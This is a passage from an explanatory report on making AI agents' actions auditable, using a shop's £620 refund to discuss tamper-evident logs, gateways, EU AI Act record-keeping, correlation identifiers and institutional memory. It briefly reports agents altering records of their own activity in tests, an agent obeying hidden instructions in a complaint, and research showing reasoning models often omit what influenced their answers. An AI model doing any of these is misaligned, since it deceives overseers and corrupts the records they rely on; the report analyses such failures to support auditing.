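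A company may also struggle to calculate these figures from its own logs, because it cannot tell what share of actions was recorded unless it knows from another source how many took place. In a test, an engineer can script ten actions and count the log entries afterwards. In daily use, the shop would need an independent source, such as the payment provider's statement, which would cover only payments. The measures are therefore much easier to use for testing an agent before it goes live than for judging last month's log.

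### Protecting the record from changes

Evidence integrity has four levels in the framework:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without detection. An ordinary database table that administrators can edit belongs here, as does the shop's support ticket.
- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder its entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- **Level 2:** a chain of hashes links the entries, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
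- **Level 3:** the system also signs entries or batches of entries digitally, and an outside party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each hash from the current entry and the previous hash, so the hash of the eighth entry is `h8 = H(entry 8, h7)`. If someone later changes £620 to £62 in that entry, its content no longer matches `h8`. They could compute a new `h8`, but then `h9` would be wrong, so they would have to recompute every later hash in the log.

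But somebody with full control of the log could recompute every hash from the eighth to the last, and the altered chain would look consistent. They could also cut off the last few entries. To detect either change, the shop needs something that person cannot replace, such as a copy of the latest hash sent to another company every day. Signatures also help against altered entries, as long as whoever controls the log does not hold the signing key.

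A hash chain is evidence that nobody altered the entries after the software wrote them, but not that the software recorded every event or that its entries were accurate. Daniel's approval never reached the shop's log, so the chain runs from the blocked attempt to the £620 refund, and every check succeeds. If a bug had made the runtime record £62, the chain would have protected the wrong amount.

The company also has to protect the log from the start. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later covers only the time after signing. An investigator who copies the logs on Monday and signs the copy can show that nobody has changed it since then, but not whether anyone changed the logs over the weekend.

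Du and Chen's design would reveal some missing entries. In their system, every message between agents carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages it acts on. If the shop's refund request had to cite Daniel's approval, and the approval was missing from the log, the auditor would find a citation to an entry that wasn't there. The design relies on several assumptions, including that nobody steals a signing key and that everyone influences each other only through the recorded channel. People in an office would break the second assumption daily. Daniel might tell Maya in the corridor to go ahead, and the conversation would go unrecorded.

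In tests, AI agents have altered records of their own activity, so a company should store its logs where the agents have no write access.

### Evidence from code scans and a gateway

Nian and colleagues offer evidence on whether agents' current records are poor. They used Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for security weaknesses without running the code, and report its results for six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program produced 617 findings. It classed 269 of them (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

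The paper uses these security findings as a proxy for poor records. It argues that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, which is doubtful as a general claim. A refund tool that accepts any amount the model sends is dangerous, but it can still log every amount accurately, while a well-secured tool might log nothing. The scan would have been more convincing if it had counted the tools that write log entries and listed the fields in those entries. Nian and colleagues themselves describe predicting auditability gaps from code as an unsolved problem.

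The number 617 should also be read with caution. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a later version of the same program produced 680 raw findings and classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plugin design, so the rate may not apply to the six projects, but it suggests that a count of findings from this program is a poor measure of real faults. One of the six projects, Generative Agents, simulates human behaviour, and another is a benchmark for machine-learning experiments. None is a commercial product of the kind a shop would buy.

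The evidence that better records are practical is stronger. Aegis, a gateway between the model and its tools, intercepts each tool call before it runs, searches the call's values for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full values, the output, the time and the decision in a hash-chained, signed log that meets level 3. Such a log would have contained both fields that the refund log lacked.

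In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The measurement does not include time spent waiting for Daniel, which users would notice.

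The attack result is limited evidence because the test used only 48 attacks, all from a curated set. Even with a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score on 48 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. A determined attacker would also study the gateway and adapt. The timing result is more robust because it depends much less on the choice of attacks. It also matters more for record-keeping, since a gateway could miss an attack and still log it properly.

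Aegis has gaps as a source of audit evidence too. It records which program made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call. It can also record only the calls that pass through it. If an engineer gives the agent a second route to the payment system, refunds made that way will be missing from the log, even if the log passes every integrity check.

The paper discloses that some of its authors built Agent Audit, Aegis and the tool behind a third set of experiments, on recovering information when logs are missing, and it calls for independent replication. It also acknowledges that it does not include a complete audit, in which all five conditions are measured on one deployed system. The framework is a careful proposal whose separate parts look feasible, but nobody has shown in practice that systems with better scores are easier to audit.

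The same caution applies to the paper's comparison with earlier work, because Nian and colleagues wrote the five conditions they used to rate it. They concluded that none of the eleven other publications they rated covered all five, but that their own paper did. The more informative result is that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection against tampering, which was one of the two most neglected conditions.

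Fuller records also create a privacy problem, which the timing tests could not measure. An entry with the full values and output of every tool call would include the customer's name, address and complaint. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but they do not establish which of these a company can use without losing evidence it will need. Data protection law may require the shop to delete some of the material an auditor would want.

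### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for some AI systems, though probably not for the shop's refund agent. The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's examples of those uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Customer refunds do not obviously belong in either group, but if the same shop used an agent to sort job applications, the duties would probably apply.

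According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can automatically record events over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

The other two articles divide the work of keeping the logs between the "provider" and the "deployer". Under the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Shavit and colleagues use "deployer" differently, to mean whoever builds and runs the system around the model. Under the Act, a shop that buys a recruitment agent is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. If the shop builds the agent itself and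 puts it into service under its own name, it is also the provider.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Applies to the design of the high-risk system | Automatic recording of relevant events |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |

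Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, and Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, both require logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires. Article 26 also sets out the deployer's other duties, which include suspending a system in some circumstances.

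None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them shortly before 2 August 2026, when they were due to apply to the Annex III uses. They now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Du and Chen's description of the logging obligation as already in force is therefore no longer reliable.

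Many existing systems may stay exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and have no logging duties under these articles until the agent's design changed significantly. Vendors frequently replace the models in their products, and it isn't obvious whether a new model would count as a significant change.

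The Act also gives no specific guidance on what data a company should record, according to the appliedAI Institute's notes on record-keeping. Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent requirement to record who checked a rejection by a recruitment agent.

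The three articles also do not mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against editing. They do not require a record of the delegation chain, or of each tool call with its values and result. A provider could argue that these details are necessary to identify risks, and a cautious one probably would. But another provider could read the same articles and produce a log that nobody could use to check whether an agent had followed a rule like the shop's £500 limit.

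The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If a vendor hosts the recruitment agent, the shop may control very few logs, and it has to keep only those. The vendor has to keep its own, but neither article requires the two companies to make their logs match. The agent may also use an email service or applicant database that belongs to a third company, which is neither provider nor deployer, and these duties would not cover that company's logs.

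The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply several of its articles, including 12 and 26. These guidelines could specify some of the missing details, such as fields and levels of protection.

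## Joining an agent's record to existing business logs

To check whether the £500 rule was followed, the auditor has to match the entry in Daniel's approval app to the payment. This is difficult because each program that handles part of a refund keeps its own log and uses its own reference numbers.

### Three places to record a refund

If the shop puts a gateway between the agent runtime and its business applications, and the gateway takes over the check that blocked the £660 request, software can record the refund at three points.

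| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript, written by the runtime | The complaint as the model received it, each tool call, and each result that came back | Results that never came back; refunds by people or other programs |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, including blocked ones, with the values and the decision | Calls that take another route; what the model read; later changes inside the application |
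| System of record, here the payment system | Every refund that took effect, whoever made it | Blocked requests; the complaint; often the look-ups |

The differences matter most when an action fails partway through. Suppose the payment system pays the £620 but its reply gets lost. The runtime times out and the agent tries again. Unless the payment system recognises the repeat, the customer receives £1,240. The transcript then contains one failed refund and one successful one, and the gateway's log probably does too, so only the payment log shows that both refunds were paid.

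This is the main reason the application that performs the action should write its own entry. It is also the only one of the three that records refunds from a route nobody knew about. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records. They want the service to record the request as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent". An agent's own record can be useful telemetry, they argue, but it cannot settle a dispute with an outside party. Their proposal is an early Internet-Draft, and they acknowledge that it would not help if a service refused to keep a record.

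In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) similarly warns that agents that record their own actions could omit or alter them. Sharif allows self-recording for agents with weak identities but recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, for the rest. The draft adds that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything, which is too generous if the same vendor runs both the agent and the gateway.

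A gateway has an advantage over the payment system because it can write an entry before anything happens. Sharif's format requires this when a program denies a decision or refers it to a person. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it also requires one entry before any payment, with another expected afterwards. In the case of the lost reply, the first entry would have no matching success, which would at least give someone a reason to check the payment log.

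### Following the refund by one identifier

A correlation identifier is a value that several systems copy into their logs so that an investigator can match the entries. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. Maya gives the ticket to the agent. The runtime creates a random identifier for the task, shortened here to T-4471, and stores it with the ticket number.
2. The runtime sends the identifier with every call. Ordinary web requests can carry it in a header defined by a standard called W3C Trace Context. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where it travels in a field called `_meta`.
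3. The gateway copies the identifier into its own log and passes it on, both to the payment system and to the app that asks Daniel for approval.
4. Each application writes the identifier into its entry, next to its own reference number.
5. The central log store collects the entries, puts the identifiers into one common field and lets an analyst search for T-4471.

Both sides have to use the same name for the field. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers documented the names because one developer might write `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break the match. Their document covers only how to pass the identifier between systems. It does not require the payment system to record the identifier in the fourth step, and an older application may have no field for it.

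The last two columns below contain the identifier when everything works, and when the payment system drops it.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry | All systems keep it | Payment system drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:31 | Support application | Maya gives ticket 8812 to the agent | T-4471 | T-4471 |
| 10:12:40 | Gateway | Blocks a refund request for £660 | T-4471 | T-4471 |
| 10:13:52 | Approval app | Daniel approves a refund of £620 | T-4471 | T-4471 |
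| 10:14:05 | Gateway | Passes on a refund request for £620 | T-4471 | T-4471 |
| 10:14:06 | Payment system | Pays £620, refund number R-2093 | T-4471 | none |
| 10:14:07 | Agent transcript | Success for the £620 request | T-4471 | T-4471 |

When every system keeps the identifier, one search returns all six entries. The auditor can see that Daniel approved the refund 14 seconds before the payment, so the agent complied with the £500 rule.

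She is relying on the clocks, though. If the approval app's clock ran 20 seconds fast, the approval would appear to come after the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz's records avoid this problem with a second value that identifies the event that led to the recorded one. If that field in the £620 request identified Daniel's approval, the order would not depend on any clock.

When the payment system drops the identifier, the search returns five entries but not the payment. The auditor can still look for a £620 refund at about 10:14, and on a quiet morning she will find it. But a shop that sells one popular coffee machine may well make two £620 refunds in the same minute, perhaps under the same login. A finance employee who starts from R-2093 is worse off, because nothing in the payment entry leads to the ticket.

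It may still be possible to join the records, because the payment system returned the refund number, R-2093, to the runtime. If the transcript or the gateway kept that response, the number appears in both records and can link them in place of the identifier. Keeping the reference numbers that applications return is an easy precaution that requires no changes to the applications.

Where the identifier gets lost also matters. If the payment system fails to record it, the search misses one entry, but if the gateway fails to pass it on, every system behind the gateway loses it.

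### How many tasks can be followed end to end

Suppose the identifier survives from the runtime to the gateway in 95% of tasks, from the gateway to the payment system in 90%, and from the payment system to the central log store in 80%. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any others. If the failures are independent, the share of tasks that an analyst can follow from end to end is

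`0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684`

or about 68%. Out of 1,000 refunds, 316 would have a break somewhere, even though each system's owner could report a fairly respectable figure. Repairs to the weakest link help most. Raising the 80% to 95% would bring the total to 81%, while making the first link perfect would bring it only to 72%. Long chains suffer badly, and ten links that each work 95% of the time would leave about 60% of tasks intact.

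Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 80%, the rate of the least reliable link. If no two failures affected the same task, it would be 65%. So assuming independence distorts the total only slightly in this example. The more serious problem is that the broken tasks tend to resemble each other.

One reason is that a software version affects every task that runs on it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the identifier to outgoing tool calls. To read the identifier on the receiving side, the toolkit has to patch the internals of version 1.x of an MCP software library, but version 2.x handles the identifier itself. If the shop ran its refund tool on version 1.x without the patch, the identifier would probably be missing from every refund until somebody noticed.

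Unusual tasks are more likely to need retries, approvals or handovers to a person, all of which involve extra software. They are also the tasks that people later investigate. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 refunds exceed £500 and so need approval, and the approval app always drops the identifier. The shop could report that 95% of its refunds are traceable but be unable to trace any that needed approval. It should therefore calculate the rate separately for each tool, software version and type of refund. It can also send a test refund through each route after every update.

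### What existing formats and products record

Several formats and products already contain such identifiers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common field names for agent telemetry. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the event log of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* does the same for an assistant that works with employees' files and applications.

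| Format or log | Values that link entries | Prompts and tool inputs | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Trace and conversation identifiers | Prompts only if the company opts in | In development |
| Agent Audit Trail | Session and record identifiers | Hashes only | Individual draft |
| Azure SRE Agent | Trace, thread and call identifiers | Tool inputs and outputs in full | Product feature, on for every agent |
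| Claude Cowork | Prompt identifier | Off by default | Product feature, off until an administrator sets a destination |

Many companies already use software from OpenTelemetry, an open project, to collect telemetry, so its conventions are the easiest to adopt, but they are unfinished. Wang (2026), on the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists a change from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An analyst with a saved search for the old name would miss every entry from newer software and get no error. OpenTelemetry asks existing software not to switch names by default, which protects old searches but can leave a company with both names in one store.

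Sampling is a bigger problem for an audit. Companies often keep only a share of their traces, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should provide early to help decide which traces to keep. A sample is enough to find out why refunds are slow, but it can't be used to investigate a refund whose trace wasn't kept.

Agent Audit Trail is closer to an audit log. It has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The word "standard" in its subtitle is premature because the draft is an individual submission, and the Internet Engineering Task Force's page for Sharif's March revision lists no publication stream or responsible area director. The current revision dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the AI Act's logging duties, which the EU has since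 postponed.

The format also links an agent's records to each other better than to anything else. No mandatory field is meant for a ticket or refund number, although an implementer could put one in the free-form details. The example in Sharif's March revision contains six records for a £500 transfer. The payment call has the outcome "success", but no record of the payment service's response follows. The £500 is readable only because an optional cost field contains it. A finance employee could not find this session by searching for the bank reference.

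Microsoft's log is much more practical to read. It has nine event types, including tool calls, handovers between agents, cloud commands and people's approvals. Each tool call produces a start event and an end event with the same call identifier, so an unfinished call is easy to spot. All nine types come from the agent's own software, while the separate Azure Activity Log is the cloud provider's record of changes to resources. Microsoft recommends the Activity Log for checking who created, changed or deleted the agent itself, and it also covers operations on the resource that stores the agent's events. Microsoft lists the trace identifier as a field of the agent's events but does not explain how to match those events to the Activity Log.

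For coding agents, the system of record is usually a code host such as GitHub, whose audit log records the account behind each action. The runtime can also write the task identifier into each commit message without any special support from the code host. An investigator should treat that identifier as unverified, because the program that writes the message can put any identifier in it.

In Claude Cowork, all events that a prompt triggers have the same `prompt.id`. A task that takes an employee three prompts therefore has three identifiers, and someone has to join those as well. Coverage depends on the app's version and the type of session, so missing records would tend to come in groups.

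None of these four causes the payment system to record an identifier. They cover the agent's side of the join fairly well, but the shop has to arrange the other side with the suppliers of its business applications.

### The argument for using the same logs

If a company buys a separate product to record everything its agents do and leaves its business logs unchanged, it may struggle to investigate ordinary mistakes. Such an investigation might start when a customer complains about an order or finance queries a payment. Neither person has a reason to open an agent's transcript, and they may not know that an agent was involved. This is less of a problem for attacks, which a security team might first notice at the gateway. The argument is based on how companies divide up their work, not on any measurement.

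To get from the payment to the transcript, the employee then needs a value that appears in both. Time and amount are sometimes enough, but they become less reliable as the number of agents grows, because more entries look alike. A refund number works as well as a trace identifier if both systems keep it.

Nobody can properly add a task identifier to a log entry afterwards. If the payment system wrote its entry without one, an investigator who adds T-4471 a month later is recording her own conclusion about which task the payment belonged to. She may be right, but the edited entry is not independent evidence of the match. The exception is when a third record captured both the task identifier and the payment's reference at the time, such as a gateway log that keeps the payment system's responses.

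These premises establish only that the application must include a key to the agent's record when it writes the business entry. They do not justify putting prompts and transcripts in the payment log or keeping all the records in one store.

### Cost, volume, privacy and tampering

Most of the work is in changing old applications. A 32-character identifier takes up almost no space, but someone has to persuade a payment supplier to accept it, store it and include it in exports. If the supplier refuses, putting the identifier in an existing free-text reference field may be enough. The shop could also start with the applications in which an agent can do the most damage and leave those it only uses for look-ups until later.

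Storage volume is a much stronger objection to logging full prompts than to logging identifiers. In the March revision, Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day, with hashes in place of text, would need 10 to 20 megabytes daily, or up to 7.2 gigabytes a year, before compression. By contrast, one of Microsoft's sample events is a model call with 29,828 input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At roughly four bytes per token, the prompt takes up about 120 kilobytes, so 10,000 such calls a day would need about 1.2 gigabytes daily.

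Privacy is harder to deal with because the identifier causes part of the problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an identifier that lets an auditor follow a task across services also lets others follow the user. Even without any content, a chain of identifiers can reveal how large a task was and who took part. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or giving each service a different one. With the second method, the shop must keep a table that maps the identifiers to each other, because it can't join the records without it.

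They also suggest storing only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere, which works well for long text. Sharif's draft goes further and calls a hash of the full content impossible to reverse, which is misleading for short, predictable values. Anyone who knows the format of a refund request could compute the hash for each plausible combination of order number and amount until one matched.

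One objection to keeping an agent's record in a business log is that the agent may be able to alter it more easily than a separate, protected log. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, the log's operator signs each statement, so an agent without the operator's key cannot forge its own record.

But keeping the same identifier in separate records also makes tampering harder. To hide the £620 refund, someone would have to alter the payment log, the gateway's log and the transcript so that they still agreed. A different person should control each one. A company that moves all three into one store with one administrator loses some of that protection.

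The identifier proves very little, because any program that has seen T-4471 can attach it to an unrelated request. The runtime or gateway should create the identifier, since an attacker could get a model to reuse an existing one. Investigators should still rely on the credential to establish who acted.

### Linking records without merging them

The shop can leave each record where it is and still get most of the benefit. The payment log stays in the payment system, and transcripts go into a restricted store that only a few people can open. The central log store receives a short line for each entry, with the identifier, the time, the name of the system and that system's reference number. An analyst who searches for T-4471 learns that a payment, an approval and a transcript exist, then asks the owner of each for the details. Sharif's draft similarly requires raw data to stay in a separate system,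 linked to the audit trail by the record identifier.

Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* (2026) proposes collecting Cowork's runtime events and Anthropic's formal audit records, giving their fields the same names, and storing them alongside identity and infrastructure logs. Cribl sells software that does this, but its advice to agree on common fields for the user, tool, approval and time is sound wherever a company stores the data.

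Linked records are slower to search than merged ones, and each link works only as long as someone else keeps the file it points to. If the shop still deletes transcripts after a week, a search for T-4471 in the second week will return a link to a deleted file.

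## Reasons and approvals that logs leave out

If the shop keeps every linked file for as long as anyone could need it, a search for T-4471 will show that Daniel approved a £620 refund 14 seconds before the payment. The search won't show why refunds over £500 need approval, whether Daniel may waive any of the shop's other rules, or what happened the last time a coffee machine arrived broken. If the shop has this knowledge at all, it is in the shop's institutional memory.

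Management researchers usually call this organisational memory. In *Organizational Memory* (1991), Walsh and Ungson define it as stored information from an organisation's history that can bear on present decisions. Their definition covers what individuals remember and the interpretations colleagues share, as well as files. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how later authors used the article, calls it the seminal work on the subject.

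An old payment log could fit that definition too, but logs and memory have different contents and different faults. Software normally logs every event of a given kind, while people write down reasons later, if at all, and only those that seem worth recording. The payment log contains £620 and R-2093. People at the shop might remember that the head of support introduced the £500 limit after a clerk refunded a machine nobody had bought, that supervisors may waive the rule about sending broken goods back, and that the last waiver led to a second claim from the same customer, though perhaps only two people know about that claim.

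### What agents read

A general-purpose model has none of this information, so companies give agents runbooks (step-by-step instructions for known problems), past tickets and incident reviews. *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that without them, an agent that investigates outages starts each session from scratch and has to rediscover the causes of failures that somebody has already explained. Some products now build their own memory. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that remembers what has happened in an on-call Slack channel, and AWS sells one that turns past investigations into "learned" skills for later ones.

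Past tickets can mislead an agent even if they are all accurate. Suppose the support agent finds six refunds for broken machines that customers never sent back. It may conclude that the shop doesn't want them back, when Daniel had waived the return rule for those customers during a courier strike. Walsh and Ungson saw a similar risk in people, who may automatically repeat a stored response when the situation needs a new one.

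The relevant rule may also be spread over several documents. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. One procedure allows differences below €250 for preferred suppliers, but a separate policy sends any difference involving medical equipment to compliance staff, whatever the amount. An agent that finds only the procedure will accept an invoice that it should have sent to compliance staff.

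Kirchdorfer and colleagues at the business software company SAP propose breaking such documents into "process atoms". Each atom holds one rule, with its source, the situations it applies to, the action it requires and its purpose. Logs leave out the purpose. The proposal requires owners, permissions and approval workflows for changes to the memory, but an atom's core attributes don't include the approver. A company that adopted the format would benefit from adding the approver's name to each atom. So far the design has only a proof of concept, in a procurement scenario.

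Some software that gives agents memory discards the reasons behind the facts it stores. Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mem++* that many systems reduce a document to short facts when they store it. A memo about refunds might become "approval limit: £500". The reason for the limit, its conditions and the name of whoever approved it don't fit that form, so they aren't stored. One such system, Mem0, also overwrites an old fact when a newer one contradicts it. If a supervisor emails a proposal to raise the limit to £750, the proposal can replace the approved limit.

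Yehia and colleagues' alternative, Mem++, keeps every document whole with its date. For a question about a past date, it searches only documents from that date or earlier, and the answering model chooses between versions. They compared it with other systems on a synthetic benchmark of 443 documents and 73 questions about one fictional organisation. With the model gpt-4.1-mini, Mem++ had the best overall score, 57.6 out of 100.

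But all eight methods scored between 14.4 and 22.7 on questions about the chain of justification behind a decision. Mem++ scored 21.5, slightly below a system that stores a graph of names and relations. It should have done far better than systems that store extracts if lost text were the main obstacle. Keeping the reasons is necessary, but a person or system still has to find the right documents and connect them. Both answering models in the comparison were small and dated, and a current one might do much better. None of the 443 documents had an author field, so the test could not show whether it helps to know who wrote a decision down.

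### What agents write

Agents also add to the memory that they and their colleagues read. The support agent's note on the coffee machine might be "Machine arrived broken, refund issued." The customer said it arrived broken, but nobody at the shop has confirmed this, and the agent left out the words "customer says". When the buying team later counts such tickets to decide whether to drop the manufacturer, it will treat the customer's claim as a fact.

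Other agents may act on the ticket within minutes. LaunchDarkly, a software company, describes three agents that take an alert from a monitoring system to a proposed code fix without routine human intervention. They pass work to each other through tickets, which they treat as the source of truth. One agent investigates and writes a plan, and another reviews it. The review can catch a bad plan, but if the investigation recorded the wrong cause, a reviewer that relies on the ticket will start with the same error.

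Copying makes the origin of such text harder to see. A ticket system usually stores the author and any correlation identifier in fields beside the text. If Maya pastes the agent's note into an email to finance, the email won't include those fields. Because it comes from Maya, finance will reasonably assume that she checked it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) describes this as a common way for agents' output to lose its link to the execution record, but doesn't measure how common. The paper proposes a way to recover authorship from the text itself. Including a line such as "Written by the support agent, ticket 8812" in the note takes less work, and the line is copied with the note unless someone deletes it.

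Finance could then quote Maya's email in a change note that proposes fewer checks on broken machines, and the support agent could later retrieve that note and treat it as policy. By then the claim would appear in three documents and seem to have support from two departments, although its only source is one customer's complaint.

### Amazon's triage agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the company's coding assistant, uses Kiro to investigate alarms. When it does this, Kiro both reads and writes institutional memory. The account is Amazon's own and promotes a product the company sells.

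In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it. The agent had a file of operational rules and an index of 107 playbooks, and it could open the playbook that matched the alarm. It could also search an archive of hundreds of past investigations. It had tools for accessing logs, tickets, Slack and code reviews, and read-only access to the company's cloud accounts.

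The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. According to the ticket, responses were stalling because of either a production bug or capacity scaling, and customers were affected. The agent listed the explanations it had ruled out and recommended a next step. Each claim linked to the query that produced it, so a later reader can check it without trusting the summary.

Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. Somarouthu describes reads as safe and says that the team can put controls on the rest. Reads are broadly safe for the systems being read, but they are also how hidden instructions reach an agent. The other 3.1% of calls must include the ticket comments. Comments change nothing on a server, but engineers use them to decide what to do, and future sessions may learn from them. The share of reads is therefore a poor measure of the agent's influence.

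The on-call engineer read the agent's diagnosis and weighed the remaining choice. Somarouthu reports that the engineer decided in one typed sentence, either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug", but does not say which. The agent's part of the ticket has evidence for every claim. If the engineer's part is only that sentence, a reader six months later will know what the engineer chose but not why. Logs have left out the reasons for most human decisions, and faster diagnosis could make this worse by leaving people less to write.

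Engineers also correct the agent and review the playbooks it drafts. The system stores each correction and adds it to every future session, so people don't have to repeat themselves, but any bad correction carries over too. Somarouthu admits that the software that captures lessons at one point accepted whatever text was waiting, and raw ticket comments ended up among the stored lessons. A passing remark could then have become an instruction in every later session. The team reviews playbooks like code, which is better because a code repository normally records who changed each line and who approved the change.

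### How many teams rely on agents' explanations

Many teams besides Kiro's use agents this way. For Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), Oxford Economics surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries in February and March. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% of respondents frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, more than half cannot measure whether the agents are right, and 38% say their organisation hasn't decided who owns a misbehaving agent.

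The second finding is probably weaker than it sounds. It seems to come from the 56% who told Cisco's researchers that they could not measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". A team without such a metric could still find out whether a diagnosis was right, for instance by checking whether the fix worked.

The survey also doesn't show that the people who rely on agents are the same people who can't measure the quality of agents' responses. If both percentages refer to all 2,050 respondents, the overlap could be anywhere from 18% to 56%. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 58% claimed to be effective at spotting invented answers, at least 14% must have claimed this despite being unable to measure response quality.

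Cisco owns Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so it benefits if customers worry about this. Catchpoint, another monitoring company, benefits too. In its survey, only 13% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could monitor the reliability of AI. I would infer from these surveys that agents' explanations of failures are already routine in many IT teams, and that few teams have good figures on how accurate those explanations are.

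The 38% without a settled owner may matter more for institutional memory than the missing metrics. If an agent blames an outage on the wrong server, its explanation can go into the incident review, which staff and other agents will read for years. A later investigation may find the real cause, but no one is responsible for correcting the review unless someone owns the agent's output.

### Whether stored reasoning explains an action

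Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a company can store that reasoning. Seifried (2025), in *The Reasoning Revolution*, argues that with it, logs can finally show why something happened. Seifried is chief innovation officer at the Cloud Security Alliance, and he bases the article on one incident from his own experience.

A colleague asked him why he had created an entry in a shared Airtable database two months earlier, but he couldn't remember creating it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry came from a token he had set up for AI tools, so he searched his AI conversations for the entry's text and immediately found the session, which contained his request and Claude's reasoning. He estimates that the analysis took 15 minutes, whereas reconstructing such an incident used to take hours.

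The stored reasoning was only one of the records that Seifried used. The audit log showed him where to look, and he knew from his own request why the entry existed. He had asked for a new project in "CINO Research", but Claude created it in a different database, the Research Initiative Tracker. Claude's reasoning explained only why it chose that database, whose tables it thought "seem more appropriate". This explanation was useful, and no ordinary log would have contained it. But Seifried accepted it because it was plausible, and he had no way to test it.

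A model can write a plausible explanation that omits what changed its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for this in Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

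Both models are old, and exam questions differ from refunds, so those percentages are not reliable estimates for an agent at work. The experiment is still a serious problem for Seifried's argument. In the earlier example of hidden text in a complaint, the agent might write "The customer has had repeated problems, so I will refund the earlier orders" and never mention the instruction it obeyed. An investigator who relied on that sentence would look for a fault in the refund policy rather than for an attacker.

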